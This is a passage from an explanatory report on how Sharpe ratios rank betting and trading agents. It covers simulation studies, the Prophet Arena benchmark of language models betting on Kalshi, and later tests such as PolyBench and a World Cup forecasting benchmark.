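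## What simulations show about rankings by Sharpe ratio

We don't know the true Sharpe ratio behind a real record, so we can't check whether a ranking put the better agent first. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true probabilities, generates thousands of records and counts how often a ranking or a test is wrong. Those error rates hold under the simulation's assumptions, but the simulation doesn't test whether real markets fit them. Most simulations of the Sharpe ratio assume returns like a fund's, which rarely wipe out the whole investment, so their results apply only partly to event contracts.

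### How often luck looks like skill

*Great year, bad Sharpe?* (Smerlak, 2024) simulated 100,000 years of 252 daily returns each for an investment with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 0.13. About 20% of the years had a measured ratio of at least 1, which is good according to the website Forbes Advisor. This happens because the standard error of an annual ratio measured over one year is about 1, so a measured ratio of 1 is less than one standard error above the true value.

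The same arithmetic applies to bets at prices near 50 cents. A true annual ratio of 0.13 is about 0.008 per day. After 252 events, an agent with a true ratio of 0.008 per event has about a 20% chance of a measured ratio above 0.063. A bettor with a real edge of three cents per contract would expect a ratio close to 0.063.

Simulations of betting, where a losing bet costs the whole stake, can also produce long lucky runs. *Artificial data in sports forecasting* (Garnica-Caparrós, Memmert and Wunderlich, 2022) simulated ten seasons of an 18-team football league. The bookmaker set odds from the true probabilities, with small errors and a 5% margin, while the bettor estimated each team's strength from past results and staked one unit per bet. The bettor's profit rose through the first half of the betting, although the expected profit, calculated from the true probabilities, was close to zero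 and falling. This was a single simulated history, so it shows that such a run can happen but not how often.

Winkelmann, Ötting and colleagues (2024), in *Are Betting Markets Inefficient?*, counted how often simulated markets with fully efficient prices go through periods that look inefficient.

Horse racing is the closest case to a record in which most bets lose the whole stake. In *Delusions of Expertise*, Browne, Rockloff and colleagues (2015) used data from 211 Australian races to simulate a gambler who places equal bets on random horses. They concluded that a real gambler would need more than 10,000 bets, with net returns above 9%, to demonstrate skill at the 5% level. The threshold is high because returns on bets at long odds vary so much. At a fair price of 5 cents for a bet that pays $1, the standard deviation is $4.36 per dollar staked, so the average return after 10,000 bets has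 a standard error of 4.4 cents. At 50 cents, the standard error would be 1 cent.

None of these three betting studies reports a Sharpe ratio, but luck in the average return affects the ratio too.

### Why the most profitable year may not have the best ratio

Smerlak ran the simulation twice, drawing returns once from a bell curve and once from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme days are much more common. With the bell curve, the years with the highest returns also tended to have the highest Sharpe ratios. With heavy tails, the years with the highest returns never had the highest ratios.

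The explanation is that one huge return raises the sample mean and the sample standard deviation together. Suppose a year of T days contains one gain x so large that the other days hardly matter. The mean m, the standard deviation s and the annual ratio are then approximately

$$m \approx \frac{x}{T}, \qquad s \approx \frac{x}{\sqrt{T}}, \qquad \sqrt{T}\,\frac{m}{s} \approx 1$$

A larger x makes the year more profitable but leaves its ratio near 1. For example, as the win grew for the bettor with one large win among 100 bets, the ratio per bet approached 1/√100, or 0.10. A year of steady, moderate gains can have a ratio of 2 or 3 with a much smaller profit.

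Smerlak found a similar pattern in the returns of 1,608 exchange-traded funds between 1995 and 2019. This is weaker evidence for the mechanism because the funds ranged from short-term bonds to commodities, and differences in their true average returns and volatilities could also cause the most profitable funds to differ from those with the best Sharpe ratios.

For event contracts, the effect depends on the mix of prices. If every bet has the same price and stake, all wins are the same size and each additional win raises both the profit and the ratio, so the most profitable agent always ranks first. With mixed prices, the most profitable agent may not rank first. Suppose two bettors each stake a dollar on each of 99 contracts at 50 cents and one at 2 cents. The first wins 50 of the 99 and also wins the longshot, for a profit of $50. The second wins 55 of the 99 but loses the longshot, for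 a profit of $10. Both have a Sharpe ratio of 0.10.

### False alarms when comparing two strategies

In *Robust Performance Hypothesis Testing with the Sharpe Ratio*, Ledoit and Wolf compared their bootstrap test with the Jobson–Korkie test. They simulated pairs of strategies with identical true ratios, so every significant difference was a false alarm. For each kind of return, they generated 5,000 records of 120 pairs of returns, or ten years of monthly data. The table shows how often each test gave a false alarm at the 5% level.

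| Simulated returns | Jobson–Korkie test | Bootstrap, single results | Bootstrap, blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, bell curve | 5.0% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| Independent, heavy tails | 10.7% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Clustered volatility, bell curve | 7.2% | 6.0% | 5.5% |
| Clustered volatility, heavy tails | 7.4% | 6.9% | 5.7% |
| Correlated over time, bell curve | 9.5% | 8.5% | 5.0% |
| Correlated over time, heavy tails | 14.5% | 7.3% | 5.1% |

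In the worst case, the standard test gave nearly three times as many false alarms as it should have. Drawing single results at random fixed this when returns were independent, but only drawing blocks of consecutive results worked well in every case.

The choice of test can change whether the difference between two real funds' Sharpe ratios is statistically significant. For two hedge funds with ten years of returns, Ledoit and Wolf obtained a p-value of 1.0% from the Jobson–Korkie test and 29.4% from the block bootstrap. For two mutual funds, the figures were 3.9% and 9.2%. The simulation measured only false alarms, not how often each test detects a real difference, so it doesn't address O'Connor's criticism that such tests have too little power.

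The 10.7% false-alarm rate also overstates the danger of heavy tails for event bets, because that simulation used a true ratio of 1 per period, about ten times a good ratio per event. Symmetric heavy tails affect the test through the uncertainty in the standard deviation, whose effect is proportional to the square of the ratio. With a true ratio of 0.10, the large-sample formulas give a false-alarm rate of about 5.1% for the same heavy-tailed returns.

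Skewness is a greater problem for bets, because its effect is proportional to the Sharpe ratio. Suppose two equally skilled agents buy favourites at 95 cents on separate events, each with a true probability of 97%. In a large sample, the Jobson–Korkie test would wrongly find a difference between their Sharpe ratios about 14% of the time. If they instead bought longshots at 1 cent with a true probability of 2%, the rate would be about 1%, so the test would be too cautious.

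### Strategies learned from data

Tests usually treat a strategy as fixed, but a machine-learning strategy depends on estimated forecasts. In *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning*, Barendse and Cheng (2026) ask what Sharpe ratio a trading rule would have if its forecasts were as good as the available information allows. They show that the usual confidence interval, calculated from the trained model's returns, can fail to contain this ratio far too often.

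In one simulation, a neural network forecast the returns of 50 to 500 assets from 25 variables, only three of which mattered. The network had 420 periods of data for training and tuning, followed by 360 periods for testing. One strategy, called market timing, invested in an index of all the assets in proportion to the index's forecast return. A second, called long-short, bought the assets with the highest forecasts and bet against those with the lowest. Each setting had 1,000 runs, and all statistical tests used a 5% significance level.

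| Rule and number of assets | Usual test rejects the true ratio | Corrected test rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Market timing, 50 assets | 6.9–10.5% | 4.5–5.3% |
| Market timing, 500 assets | 34.0–54.4% | 4.9–7.4% |
| Long-short, 50 assets | 18.6–19.8% | 9.9–10.9% |
| Long-short, 500 assets | 13.2–15.2% | 4.8–6.6% |

Adding assets made the usual test worse for market timing. The random movements of individual assets average out in a larger index, but errors in forecasting a factor that affects all of them do not. These errors therefore become large relative to the remaining noise.

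More data doesn't necessarily help either. In a simplified example, Barendse and Cheng prove that the bias, measured in standard errors, is proportional to √T × a, where T is the number of periods and a is the size of the forecasting error. If a is proportional to 1/∛T, then 64 times as much data divides a by 4 and multiplies √T by 8, so the bias doubles. With their correction, the remaining bias is proportional to √T × a², so it would halve.

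The test statistics drifted upward for market timing and downward for long-short, so imperfect forecasts can make a strategy look better, as they do in the simplified example. The model in that example omits part of the signal that would have made the largest positions even larger. This hardly changes the average return but removes some of the largest wins. Because large wins count as risk, the Sharpe ratio rises.

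An AI agent's results on new events directly measure whether that particular trained model makes good bets, and the usual standard error does not have this bias for that question. The bias arises when the same record is used as evidence of what the information or the training method could achieve. Barendse and Cheng's correction also requires positions that change smoothly with the forecast. It does not apply to a rule that puts a whole dollar on Yes or No, because the bet switches sides abruptly when the forecast crosses the market price.

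### Rankings that depend on how orders fill

A simulated market also needs rules for when orders fill and at what price. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (Xue, 2026) tested whether these rules affect the ranking of twelve trading policies. Five used language models, which read recent prices and gave a signal for each asset. The other seven followed mechanical rules such as buying and holding or allocating money at random. In the main test, all twelve traded two assets on the same synthetic price paths, ten for each of three kinds of market, and made 12 decisions on each path.

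Xue compared how policies ranked in a near-ideal setting, where every order fills immediately, and in a default setting that delays orders by one period and adds trading costs. Xue measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if as many pairs swap places as keep their order. In calm markets, tau was 0.82, so about 6 of the 66 pairs of policies swapped places. In volatile markets, it was 0.21, so about 26 pairs did. The 95% intervals are wide, from 0.48 to 0.94 in calm markets and from 0.00 to 0.52 in volatile ones, and they overlap slightly.

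In the volatile markets, the mechanical rules took the top five places under near-ideal execution, and the random allocator ranked above every language model. Under the default setting, four of the top five were language models, and DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from ninth to second. Neither ranking is good evidence about which group trades better, because the uncertainty in the Sharpe ratios is larger than most of the differences between them.

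Rankings by total return were more stable, with a tau of 0.70 in the volatile markets. Xue attributes the difference to estimating the standard deviation from only 12 returns. A delayed order that changes one or two of them may barely affect the final profit but noticeably change the measured risk. For a fixed set of 11 policies, agreement between the Sharpe rankings rose from 0.24 to 0.85 with ten assets instead of two. The low figure therefore applies to a short test with few assets and closely matched policies.

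Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt. To measure this, Xue ran some of them several times on the same price paths. Differences between repeated runs accounted for about 17% of the variation in results on average, ranging from almost nothing to 53%, and differences between price paths accounted for the rest. At 17%, even unlimited repeats on the same ten paths would reduce the standard error of a model's average result by only about 9%. Testing on more paths is therefore much more useful than repeating runs on the same ones.

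Agents that buy event contracts and hold them until settlement are less exposed to delays, because each bet needs only one purchase. But paying one cent more than the assumed price lowers the Sharpe ratios of the three good bets compared earlier about as much as a one-point error in the probability does, which is enough to rank the near-even bet above the favourite.

### How often the better bettor ranks first

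Johnstone (*Economic Darwinism*, 2007) simulated a market in which gamblers bet against a bookmaker, and asked which forecaster a gambler should follow. Ranking the forecasters by the accuracy of their probabilities was more likely to put them in the right order than ranking them by past trading profits. A forecast between the buying and selling prices leads to no trade, according to the blog Overcoming Bias, so it adds nothing to the profit record but can still improve an accuracy score. Wunderlich and Memmert (*Are betting returns a useful measure of accuracy in (sports) forecasting?*, 2020) used a simulation and data from three sports to show that bettors can make money without having more accurate forecasts.

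Neither study ranks bettors by Sharpe ratio, but for simple bets the error rate can be calculated directly from the probabilities of winning. Suppose a skilled agent and an unskilled one each make 100 one-dollar bets at the same price, on separate events. The unskilled agent pays a fair price, while the skilled one has the edge shown in the table. An agent with no wins ranks last.

| Price | True probability for the skilled agent | Skilled agent ranks higher | Tie | Unskilled agent ranks higher |
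|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.95 | 97% | 71% | 11% | 18% |
| $0.50 | 55% | 74% | 4% | 22% |
| $0.01 | 2% | 61% | 21% | 18% |

After 1,000 bets, the skilled agent ranks higher about 99% of the time at the first two prices and 96% of the time at 1 cent. A ranking by total profit would be wrong in the same cases, because at a single price both rankings depend only on the number of wins.

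## Prophet Arena: 23 language models ranked against not betting

Yang and colleagues ranked 23 language models by what bets based on their forecasts would have earned on Kalshi. One of their rankings uses the Sharpe ratio and compares each model's return with 1, the return from not betting.

### The events and the forecasts

The Prophet Arena benchmark picks 20 open Kalshi events a day, favouring heavily traded and varied ones. The October 2025 paper uses 1,367 events that had settled by 11 October. Sports make up 76% of them, entertainment 8% and politics 7%. The events contain 72,136 yes-or-no markets, an average of 53 each.

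Every model receives the latest prices and the same news reports, which GPT-4o finds by searching the web. Each model then gives a probability for each market. Prophet Arena repeats the question as the event approaches, each time halfway between the last forecast and the close. Yang and colleagues drop forecasts made in the final three hours, when prices reflect breaking news sooner than the models' forecasts do. Some models appear more than once among the 23 entries. GPT-5, for example, appears with three levels of reasoning effort.

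### A rule that always spends the dollar

The models only forecast, and the forced-betting rule places a dollar in each market. With p as the model's probability of Yes, and q_Y and q_N as the prices of the two contracts, it spends the dollar on Yes if

$$\frac{p}{q_Y} \ge \frac{1-p}{q_N}$$

and all of it on No otherwise. The two sides of the inequality are the gross returns that the model would expect from a dollar spent on each contract. Someone who trusts the forecast and doesn't mind risk would choose this way if the dollar had to be spent. Someone who could keep the dollar would also check that the better of the two returns is above 1, and the rule omits that check.

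The check matters because of trading costs. Suppose Yes costs 52 cents and No costs 50, so the pair costs $1.02 but always pays $1. If a model puts the probability of Yes at 51%, the expected return on either contract is about 98 cents on the dollar. The model should not bet, but the rule makes it buy Yes. If the two prices add up to 1 + c and the true probability is the Yes price divided by that sum, a dollar on either side returns 1/(1 + c) on average. A bettor without an edge therefore loses a little on average in every market.

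Costs take a larger share of the stake when a contract is cheap. If a contract worth 1.5 cents sells for 2, the buyer loses a quarter of the stake on average. The rule often buys such contracts because it bets on whichever side the model rates as more likely than the market does, however small the difference. Yang and colleagues found that models tend to give less extreme probabilities than the market, even when they are given the prices. If Yes costs 97 cents and a model's probability is 90%, the rule puts the whole dollar on No at 3 cents, even though both figures make the event very likely. If the market is right, that bet loses the dollar 97% of the time.

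The rule can also make a more accurate forecast less profitable. In an example from the paper's appendix, an event has a true probability of 60% and a price of 50 cents. A forecast of 45% is closer to the truth than one of 90%, but it leads to a bet on No, which loses 20 cents per dollar on average. The 90% forecast leads to a bet on Yes, which gains 20 cents per dollar on average.

### The market as a competitor

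Yang and colleagues add a 24th entry, the market baseline, an artificial forecaster whose probabilities are the market's own. Under these probabilities, both contracts in every market have the same expected return, so the baseline's bets depend entirely on how the rule breaks ties. The paper is inconsistent about this, because the baseline would buy Yes in every market under the inequality in the main text, but No in every market under two passages in the appendix. The same ambiguity affects any model that repeats the market price.

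The choice can change the baseline's risk considerably. In one football match in the paper, Real Madrid against Al Hilal, the prices were about 74 cents for Madrid, 15 for a draw and 14 for Al Hilal. If we rescale these to add up to 1 and treat them as the true probabilities, a bettor who puts a dollar on Yes in all three markets has a standard deviation of 86 cents per dollar staked, compared with 36 cents for one who puts a dollar on No in all three. If both lost an average of 10 cents per dollar, their Sharpe ratios would be −0.12 and −0.28. When two teams play and a draw is impossible, the two policies give identical results, because No on one team is the same bet as Yes on the other.

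The baseline got back an average of 89.9 cents per dollar. Its loss of about 10 cents is more than the 3 cents implied by the Real Madrid prices, but buying Yes on many overpriced longshots could explain the difference. How much of the trading cost the simulation includes is also unclear, because the main text gives the two contracts separate prices, while the appendix assumes that No costs 1 minus the price of Yes. If the prices were rescaled to add up to 1, the loss would have to come from inaccurate prices or bad luck. Either way, a model that ranks above the baseline has beaten a bettor who always buys the same kind of contract, which is a lower standard than beating the market.

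### The ranking by Sharpe ratio

Yang and colleagues calculate the ratio in an appendix, taking the mean and standard deviation over events. They adjust for volatility because most events pay little or nothing and a few pay a lot. The University of Chicago's *Breaking new ground in machine learning and AI* describes one large payoff. OpenAI's o3-mini gave Toronto FC a 30% chance of winning when the price was 11 cents, and earned about nine times the stake when the team won.

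A single win of that size can change a model's rank. A model with an average loss of 6 cents and a standard deviation of 80 cents has a ratio of −0.075. One more event with a profit of $8.09 would raise the ratio to −0.065. The profit reduces the average loss, and because the model is still losing overall, the added volatility also moves the ratio closer to zero.

OpenAI's o3 came first with a Sharpe ratio of −0.0131. The market baseline scored −0.0897 and the last entry −0.1842. All 24 ratios are negative, so an agent that never bet, which scores 0 by convention, would have ranked above every model. The October abstract nevertheless includes the phrase "promising market returns". In the more cautious abstract of the version for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Yang and colleagues write that many models "struggle to reach parity with market forecasts".

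The ranking by average return is very different. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 is first by average return but only 14th by Sharpe ratio, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is 17th by average return and third by Sharpe ratio. If both tables are right, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost more money than most models but had much more volatile results, and higher volatility raises a losing bettor's Sharpe ratio by moving it closer to zero.

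### How much of the ranking is luck

With 1,367 events, the standard error of each ratio is about 1/√1,367, or 0.027. Eleven of the 24 entries are within two standard errors of zero, so their losses could be bad luck. The baseline is 3.3 standard errors below zero and the last entry is 6.8 below, so their losses are hard to attribute to chance.

The 95% interval for o3's ratio runs from about −0.07 to 0.04. The upper end corresponds to a gain of 2 cents on each 50-cent contract, so the data don't rule out a modest edge. A model would need a true ratio of about 0.076, or a gain of nearly 4 cents per 50-cent contract after costs, to have an 80% chance of a significantly positive result in this test. Smaller edges could have been missed in any of the models.

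These figures assume that every entry covers all 1,367 events and that the events are independent. Two events about the same match would not be independent, and if the record were equivalent to only 700 independent events, the standard error would be 0.038. Skewness matters less here because the ratios are small. Even with the skewness of a 1-cent longshot, o3's standard error would rise by only about 5%.

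Luck alone probably doesn't explain the whole spread of scores. If 24 equally good bettors made unrelated bets, we would expect a gap of about 0.105 between the best and worst Sharpe ratios, and the actual gap is 0.171. But neighbouring entries are only 0.007 apart on average, about a quarter of a standard error. The ranking can separate the top from the bottom, but it is weak evidence that the third model is better than the eighth.

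### Is the ratio more stable than the average return?

Yang and colleagues present the ratio as "a more stable comparison of models' economic performance" than the average return. They report intervals for the average returns but none for the ratios, so readers can't check that claim directly.

Dividing a single model's profit or loss by its standard deviation doesn't make the result more certain. GPT-5 got back 94.3 cents per dollar, with a 95% interval of 4.2 cents either way, so its loss of 5.7 cents is about 2.7 standard errors from breaking even. Dividing the loss by the standard deviation divides its standard error by nearly the same number, so the result is still about 2.7 standard errors from zero.

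Dividing by the standard deviation gives all the models roughly the same standard error. The interval around the average return of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 is plus or minus 10.1 cents, more than twice as wide as GPT-5's, but the two models' Sharpe ratios are about equally uncertain. This makes the scores easier to compare, but it doesn't make the order more likely to be right. In Xue's simulations, rankings by Sharpe ratio were less stable than rankings by total return when markets were volatile. A direct test would be to split the events at random into two halves and check whether the models rank in the same order in both. The subset of 100 events that Yang and colleagues released is too small for this, since each ratio would have a standard error of about 0.10 even before the split.

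### Two tables that do not fit together

Dividing a model's average loss by its Sharpe ratio should give its standard deviation. This comes to about 3.1 dollars per dollar staked for o3 and about 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.1. If each event had a single fairly priced market, o3 would have to bet only on 9-cent longshots to get its figure, and Claude Opus 4.1 only on 95-cent favourites. Yet both models faced the same kinds of markets, mostly sports, and the same rule placed their bets.

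The published confidence intervals for the average returns fit neither a standard deviation of 3.1 nor one of 0.24. With 1,367 independent events, the first would give an interval of about 16 cents either way, and the second would give just over 1 cent. The six entries in the paper's main results table have intervals between 4.0 and 10.1 cents. Under the same assumption, we can also work backwards from those intervals to a standard deviation and a Sharpe ratio for each entry.

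| Entry | Average return | 95% interval | Implied standard deviation | Implied Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.943 | ± 0.042 | 0.79 | −0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.909 | ± 0.101 | 1.91 | −0.05 |
| Market baseline | 0.899 | ± 0.043 | 0.81 | −0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.883 | ± 0.053 | 1.00 | −0.12 |
| Grok-4 | 0.864 | ± 0.052 | 0.98 | −0.14 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.805 | ± 0.040 | 0.75 | −0.26 |

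The baseline's implied ratio is −0.12, while the published one is −0.09. Llama 4 Scout's implied ratio is −0.26, well below the worst ratio that Yang and colleagues report for any entry. The mismatch therefore extends beyond o3 and Claude Opus 4.1. The table also shows the problem with ranking losing bettors by this ratio. Claude Sonnet 4 loses 3.4 cents more per dollar than GPT-5, but its implied ratio is higher because its returns vary more.

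One possible explanation is that the two tables weight events differently. The main text defines the average return over markets, so an event with 60 markets counts 60 times as much as an event with one, while the ratio uses an average over events. If the tables do use different averages, dividing a figure in one by a figure in the other doesn't give a standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 0.8, o3's ratio would correspond to an average loss of about 1 cent per event, compared with about 4 cents in the other table, which is a plausible gap. In that case, some models would have changed places because one table gives more weight to events with many markets, not because their risks differed.

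Unequal numbers of events could also be part of the explanation. Claude Opus 4.1 is not in the appendix's list of evaluated models, which suggests that Yang and colleagues added it late, perhaps with fewer events. But with a standard deviation of 0.24, an interval of 5 cents either way would mean the model had bet on about 90 events. For o3, the same interval and a standard deviation of 3.1 would require about 15,000 observations, more than ten times the number of events. Counting each repeated forecast as a separate observation might produce such a number, but the paper's formulas assume one forecast per event.

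A third possibility is that the tables come from different versions of the data, since Yang and colleagues revised the paper in December 2025. The published figures don't show which explanation is right. The finding that every entry lost money doesn't depend on the standard deviations, because a negative ratio requires an average return below 1. But the standard deviations affect the ranking, so o3's first place and Claude Opus 4.1's 14th are both doubtful.

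### The leaderboard after 2025

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Prophet Arena has continued to collect forecasts, and the University of Chicago describes a live leaderboard that updates as events settle. Lightning Rod says in an undated post, *How we built the number 1 AI forecaster*, that its Foresight V3 model reached first place, ahead of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. First place doesn't imply a profit, as o3's result shows.

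Later papers that use Prophet Arena rely on other measures. *ForeDreamer* (2026) tests forecasting agents on 1,200 Prophet Arena questions. Its main measure is the Brier score (the average squared difference between a probability and the outcome), and its secondary measure is the average market return. *Live-Evo* (2026) reports the same two measures on 500 questions but uses a different betting rule, which buys a contract only when the forecast is above the price. That rule can skip individual outcomes but rarely a whole event, because when the forecasts and the prices each add up to 1, at least one forecast must be above its price unless every forecast equals its price.

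### Newer models with a different betting rule

Gu, Kagan and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on the October paper, tested newer models in July 2026 (*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, 2026). They write that every agent on the earlier leaderboard lost money, although several forecast more accurately than the market, and they attribute much of the problem to how forecasts are turned into bets.

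Their preferred rule makes the number of contracts proportional to the disagreement between the forecast p and the price q. It makes no bet when the forecast falls in the gap between the buying and selling prices, so a model can abstain. Let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Before costs, the profit from 2(p − q) contracts is then

$$2(p-q)(o-q) = \left[(o-q)^2-(o-p)^2\right] + (p-q)^2$$

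A negative number of Yes contracts means buying No. The part in square brackets is the market's squared error minus the model's, which is positive when the model was more accurate. The last term is never negative, so a model that is more accurate than the market on average makes money before costs, and a slightly less accurate one can still make money if its forecasts differ enough from the market's prices.

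The new rule also puts much less money into longshots. If a model gives a 3% chance to an event priced at 1 cent, the October rule spends $1 on 100 contracts, while the new rule spends 0.04 cents on 0.04 contracts.

Gu and colleagues applied this rule and several simpler ones to 94,453 forecasts by 18 models, each of which forecast at least 600 settled events on Kalshi and Polymarket. The simulation uses separate buying and selling prices but assumes the bets don't move them. The table shows profit as a percentage of money staked for five of the better models. Letters after a name indicate different prompts. The last two columns were calculated by subtracting the differences that Gu and colleagues report between rules.

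| Model | Contracts proportional to disagreement | Only the largest disagreement in each event | Smaller bets on larger disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +38.9% | +8.8% | −0.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +29.0% | −19.3% | −4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +26.7% | −13.2% | −1.8% |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | +16.8% | −3.5% | −1.8% |
| GPT-5.5 (C) | +7.3% | +3.7% | +0.3% |

Under the first rule, the gains of the top four are statistically significant. The 95% interval for Gemini 3.1 Pro is 27% to 51%. For GPT-5.5 (C), it is −3% to 17%, so it may only have broken even. The first three models were also more accurate than the market. Both versions of GPT-5.5 were less accurate than the market, and their gains came from the disagreement term, the last in the formula. For GPT-5.5 (B), the accuracy term cost 15.4% of the money staked and the disagreement term added 32.2%.

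So some newer models do better than not betting, at least in simulation. Better forecasts and a better betting rule both contributed, since the same forecasts can gain or lose money depending on the rule. DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4, two of the older model families from the October test, still lost about 5% under a related rule that bets less heavily on large disagreements. None of the simpler rules in the main comparison stakes the same dollar amount on every market, so the comparison doesn't show whether the newer models would break even under the October rule.

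### The ratio in the follow-up

Gu and colleagues do not calculate Sharpe ratios for these simulated bets. They write that a ratio would be "uninformative" because each event settles independently and most of the models have negative returns. This is a change from the October paper, which ranked models by Sharpe ratio. The negative returns are a sound reason if the purpose is to rank losing models. The independence of events is a less convincing reason, because independent results make the ratio easier to estimate, although they don't form the daily series that an annual ratio requires.

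They do report a Sharpe ratio for a small test with real money. An agent using Gemini 3 and the new rule traded on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. It turned $200 into $360.67, a gain of 80%, after $26.31 in fees. Without the three best and three worst trades, the gain would have been 24%. The annualised Sharpe ratio was 3.35, with a 90% interval from 0.90 to 6.12.

The annual figure makes a short record look stronger than it is. Dividing by √365 gives a ratio of 0.18 per day, and 26 days at that ratio give a t-statistic of 0.9. If the daily returns were independent and normally distributed, the 90% interval for the annual ratio would run from about −3 to 9.5, more than twice the width of the published one. A few very profitable days would skew the returns and narrow the interval, but with 26 results the skewness correction can't reduce it to the published width. Gu and colleagues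 say the test was meant to show whether the rule could work with real spreads, fees and limited liquidity, not to establish a reliable profit.

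## Other trading records of AI agents

Several other groups tested AI agents in 2025 and 2026 under rules that let the agent hold back some or all of its money, so it could choose not to bet. Only some report a Sharpe ratio, which may be per trade, per day or per year.

### One week of contracts on Polymarket

*PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) recorded prices, orders and news for 38,666 Polymarket contracts between 6 and 12 February 2026. In a simulation, seven language models could bet on or skip each of the 5,097 contracts that had settled and had both news and a recorded order book. The software discarded bets in which the model's stated confidence was below 60%. Skipped contracts don't count in the results. Each stake was $10 times the model's confidence.

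The ratio is calculated per trade, and its formula includes no reference return. Some of the ratios are negative, and gross returns cannot be negative, so the returns must be profits as a share of the stake. The ratio therefore compares trading with holding idle cash. The last column below divides the equal-stake return by the ratio and is approximate because the published ratios have only two decimals.

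| Model | Return, equal stakes | Return, weighted by confidence | Sharpe ratio per trade | Implied standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | +11.1% | +17.6% | 0.02 | about 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +4.1% | +6.2% | 0.01 | about 4 |
| Trinity Large | −12.4% | −9.2% | −0.02 | about 6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −15.3% | −11.4% | −0.03 | about 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −15.9% | −12.1% | −0.17 | 0.9 |
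| GPT-OSS-120B | −19.4% | −17.8% | −0.22 | 0.9 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −26.1% | −25.2% | −0.22 | 1.2 |

DeepSeek and Grok lost nearly the same share of their stakes, but DeepSeek's Sharpe ratio is much closer to zero because its results varied about five times as much. Trinity's ratio is only 0.03 below Gemini's, although Trinity lost 12% and Gemini made money.

The two profits could easily be luck. Each model made about 5,100 predictions and fewer trades, because it skipped some. Even 5,100 independent trades would give each ratio a standard error of 0.014, so MiMo is about 1.4 standard errors above zero and Gemini less than one. The trades also weren't independent. The full dataset has nearly eight contracts per event. If the same is true of the contracts used for betting, and results within an event have a correlation of 0.3, then 5,100 trades are equivalent to about 1,700 independent ones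 and the standard error is 0.024. Correlation between events would raise it further, since every contract on that week's Bitcoin price depended on the same few days of trading. One week of overlapping contracts is enough to show that Grok, GPT-OSS and MiniMax bet badly that week, but not that MiMo would make money in another week.

Cheng and colleagues also sort the bets by the reason the model gave. The highest Sharpe ratio in their results, 1.03, is for MiMo's "stable yield" bets, which returned 0.4%. MiMo made at most about 36 of these bets, and all of them must have won, because one lost stake among 36 would have raised the standard deviation to about 17%. Gemini gave the same reason for up to 1,450 bets, which lost 0.1% and had a ratio of 0.00. MiMo's bets on news returned 50% but had a ratio of 0.04.

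All these results are for small bets. When Cheng and colleagues raised the base stake toward $1,000, the profits of both winning models shrank, because larger orders used up the cheapest offers.

### The same forecasts with different stakes

The Raven-Agent replay described earlier is a cleaner test of the decision to bet, because only the betting rules differ. The Sharpe ratio again treats each trade as one observation and uses idle cash as the reference. Both its mean and its standard deviation weight each trade by its stake, so moving money from one bet to another changes the ratio, but doubling every stake doesn't.

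Wang and colleagues also tried a fifth rule, which spread the same $580 over the same 58 forecasts in proportion to the gap between the forecast and the price. The loss grew from 10.7% to 55.5%, and the Sharpe ratio fell from −0.20 to −0.91, with a 95% interval from −1.42 to −0.44. The rule put the most money on the forecasts that disagreed most with the market, and those were apparently the worst.

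The archive holds only 59 decisions to trade, of which 44 reached an executable order, and the researchers could match only 18 to actual purchases. The replay uses 58 forecasts before filtering and 42 after it, and the paper doesn't reconcile these counts with the 44. The 844 candidate entries behind the decisions cover just 222 markets, so the agent considered each market nearly four times on average. If it also traded the same markets repeatedly, the published intervals are too narrow, because their calculation assumes that every trade is independent.

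Wang and colleagues then added 90 trades from an earlier deployment. At $10 each, these gained 10.9%, while the 42 filtered trades in the main archive had lost 4.7%. Together, the 132 trades gained 5.9%, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.10 and an interval from −0.07 to 0.27. With the added trades, the filtered agent's result changes from slightly worse than not betting to slightly better, but neither result is clearly different from zero. The earlier archive contains no rejected forecasts, so it doesn't help show how the filters affect returns.

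### Declined bets at the World Cup

Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, asked four chatbots to forecast all 104 matches of the tournament about a day before each kickoff. For each match, a model could stake up to $100 of virtual money at real bookmaker odds or decline to bet. The study measures profit, so a declined bet scores zero, and it reports no Sharpe ratio. The models declined 81 of their 416 chances to bet.

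| Model | Bets | Declined | Total staked | Profit | Return on stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 104 | 0 | $6,305 | +$650 | +10.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 | 1 | $8,660 | +$322 | +3.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | 49 | $1,471 | +$118 | +8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | 31 | $1,519 | −$275 | −18.1% |

Three of the four models did better than not betting. GPT-5.5 did not bet on almost half the matches and earned more per dollar staked than Gemini, but less in total. The models' forecasts hardly explain the differences in their results, because all four rated the same result most likely in 92% of matches. They differed in how much they staked and how often they bet against the favourite. Claude did so in 58% of its bets and lost 24% of the money staked on them.

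Betting on favourites was a harder benchmark to beat than holding idle cash. Ding and colleagues calculate that a flat $100 on the bookmaker's favourite in every match would have earned $1,041, more than any of the models earned. That rule involves no forecasting, and with a bookmaker's margin of about 5% it should have lost roughly $500. Favourites happened to do well in this tournament, and Grok and Gemini also benefited from that luck because they backed favourites in most of their bets.

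We can estimate a ratio for the favourites rule because its stakes were equal. The favourite won 71 times, so an average winning bet paid about $161, and the standard deviation was about 75 cents per dollar staked. The ratio is about 0.13 per match, with a standard error of 0.10, so 104 matches are too few to distinguish even this record from breaking even.

### Accounts that did not trade

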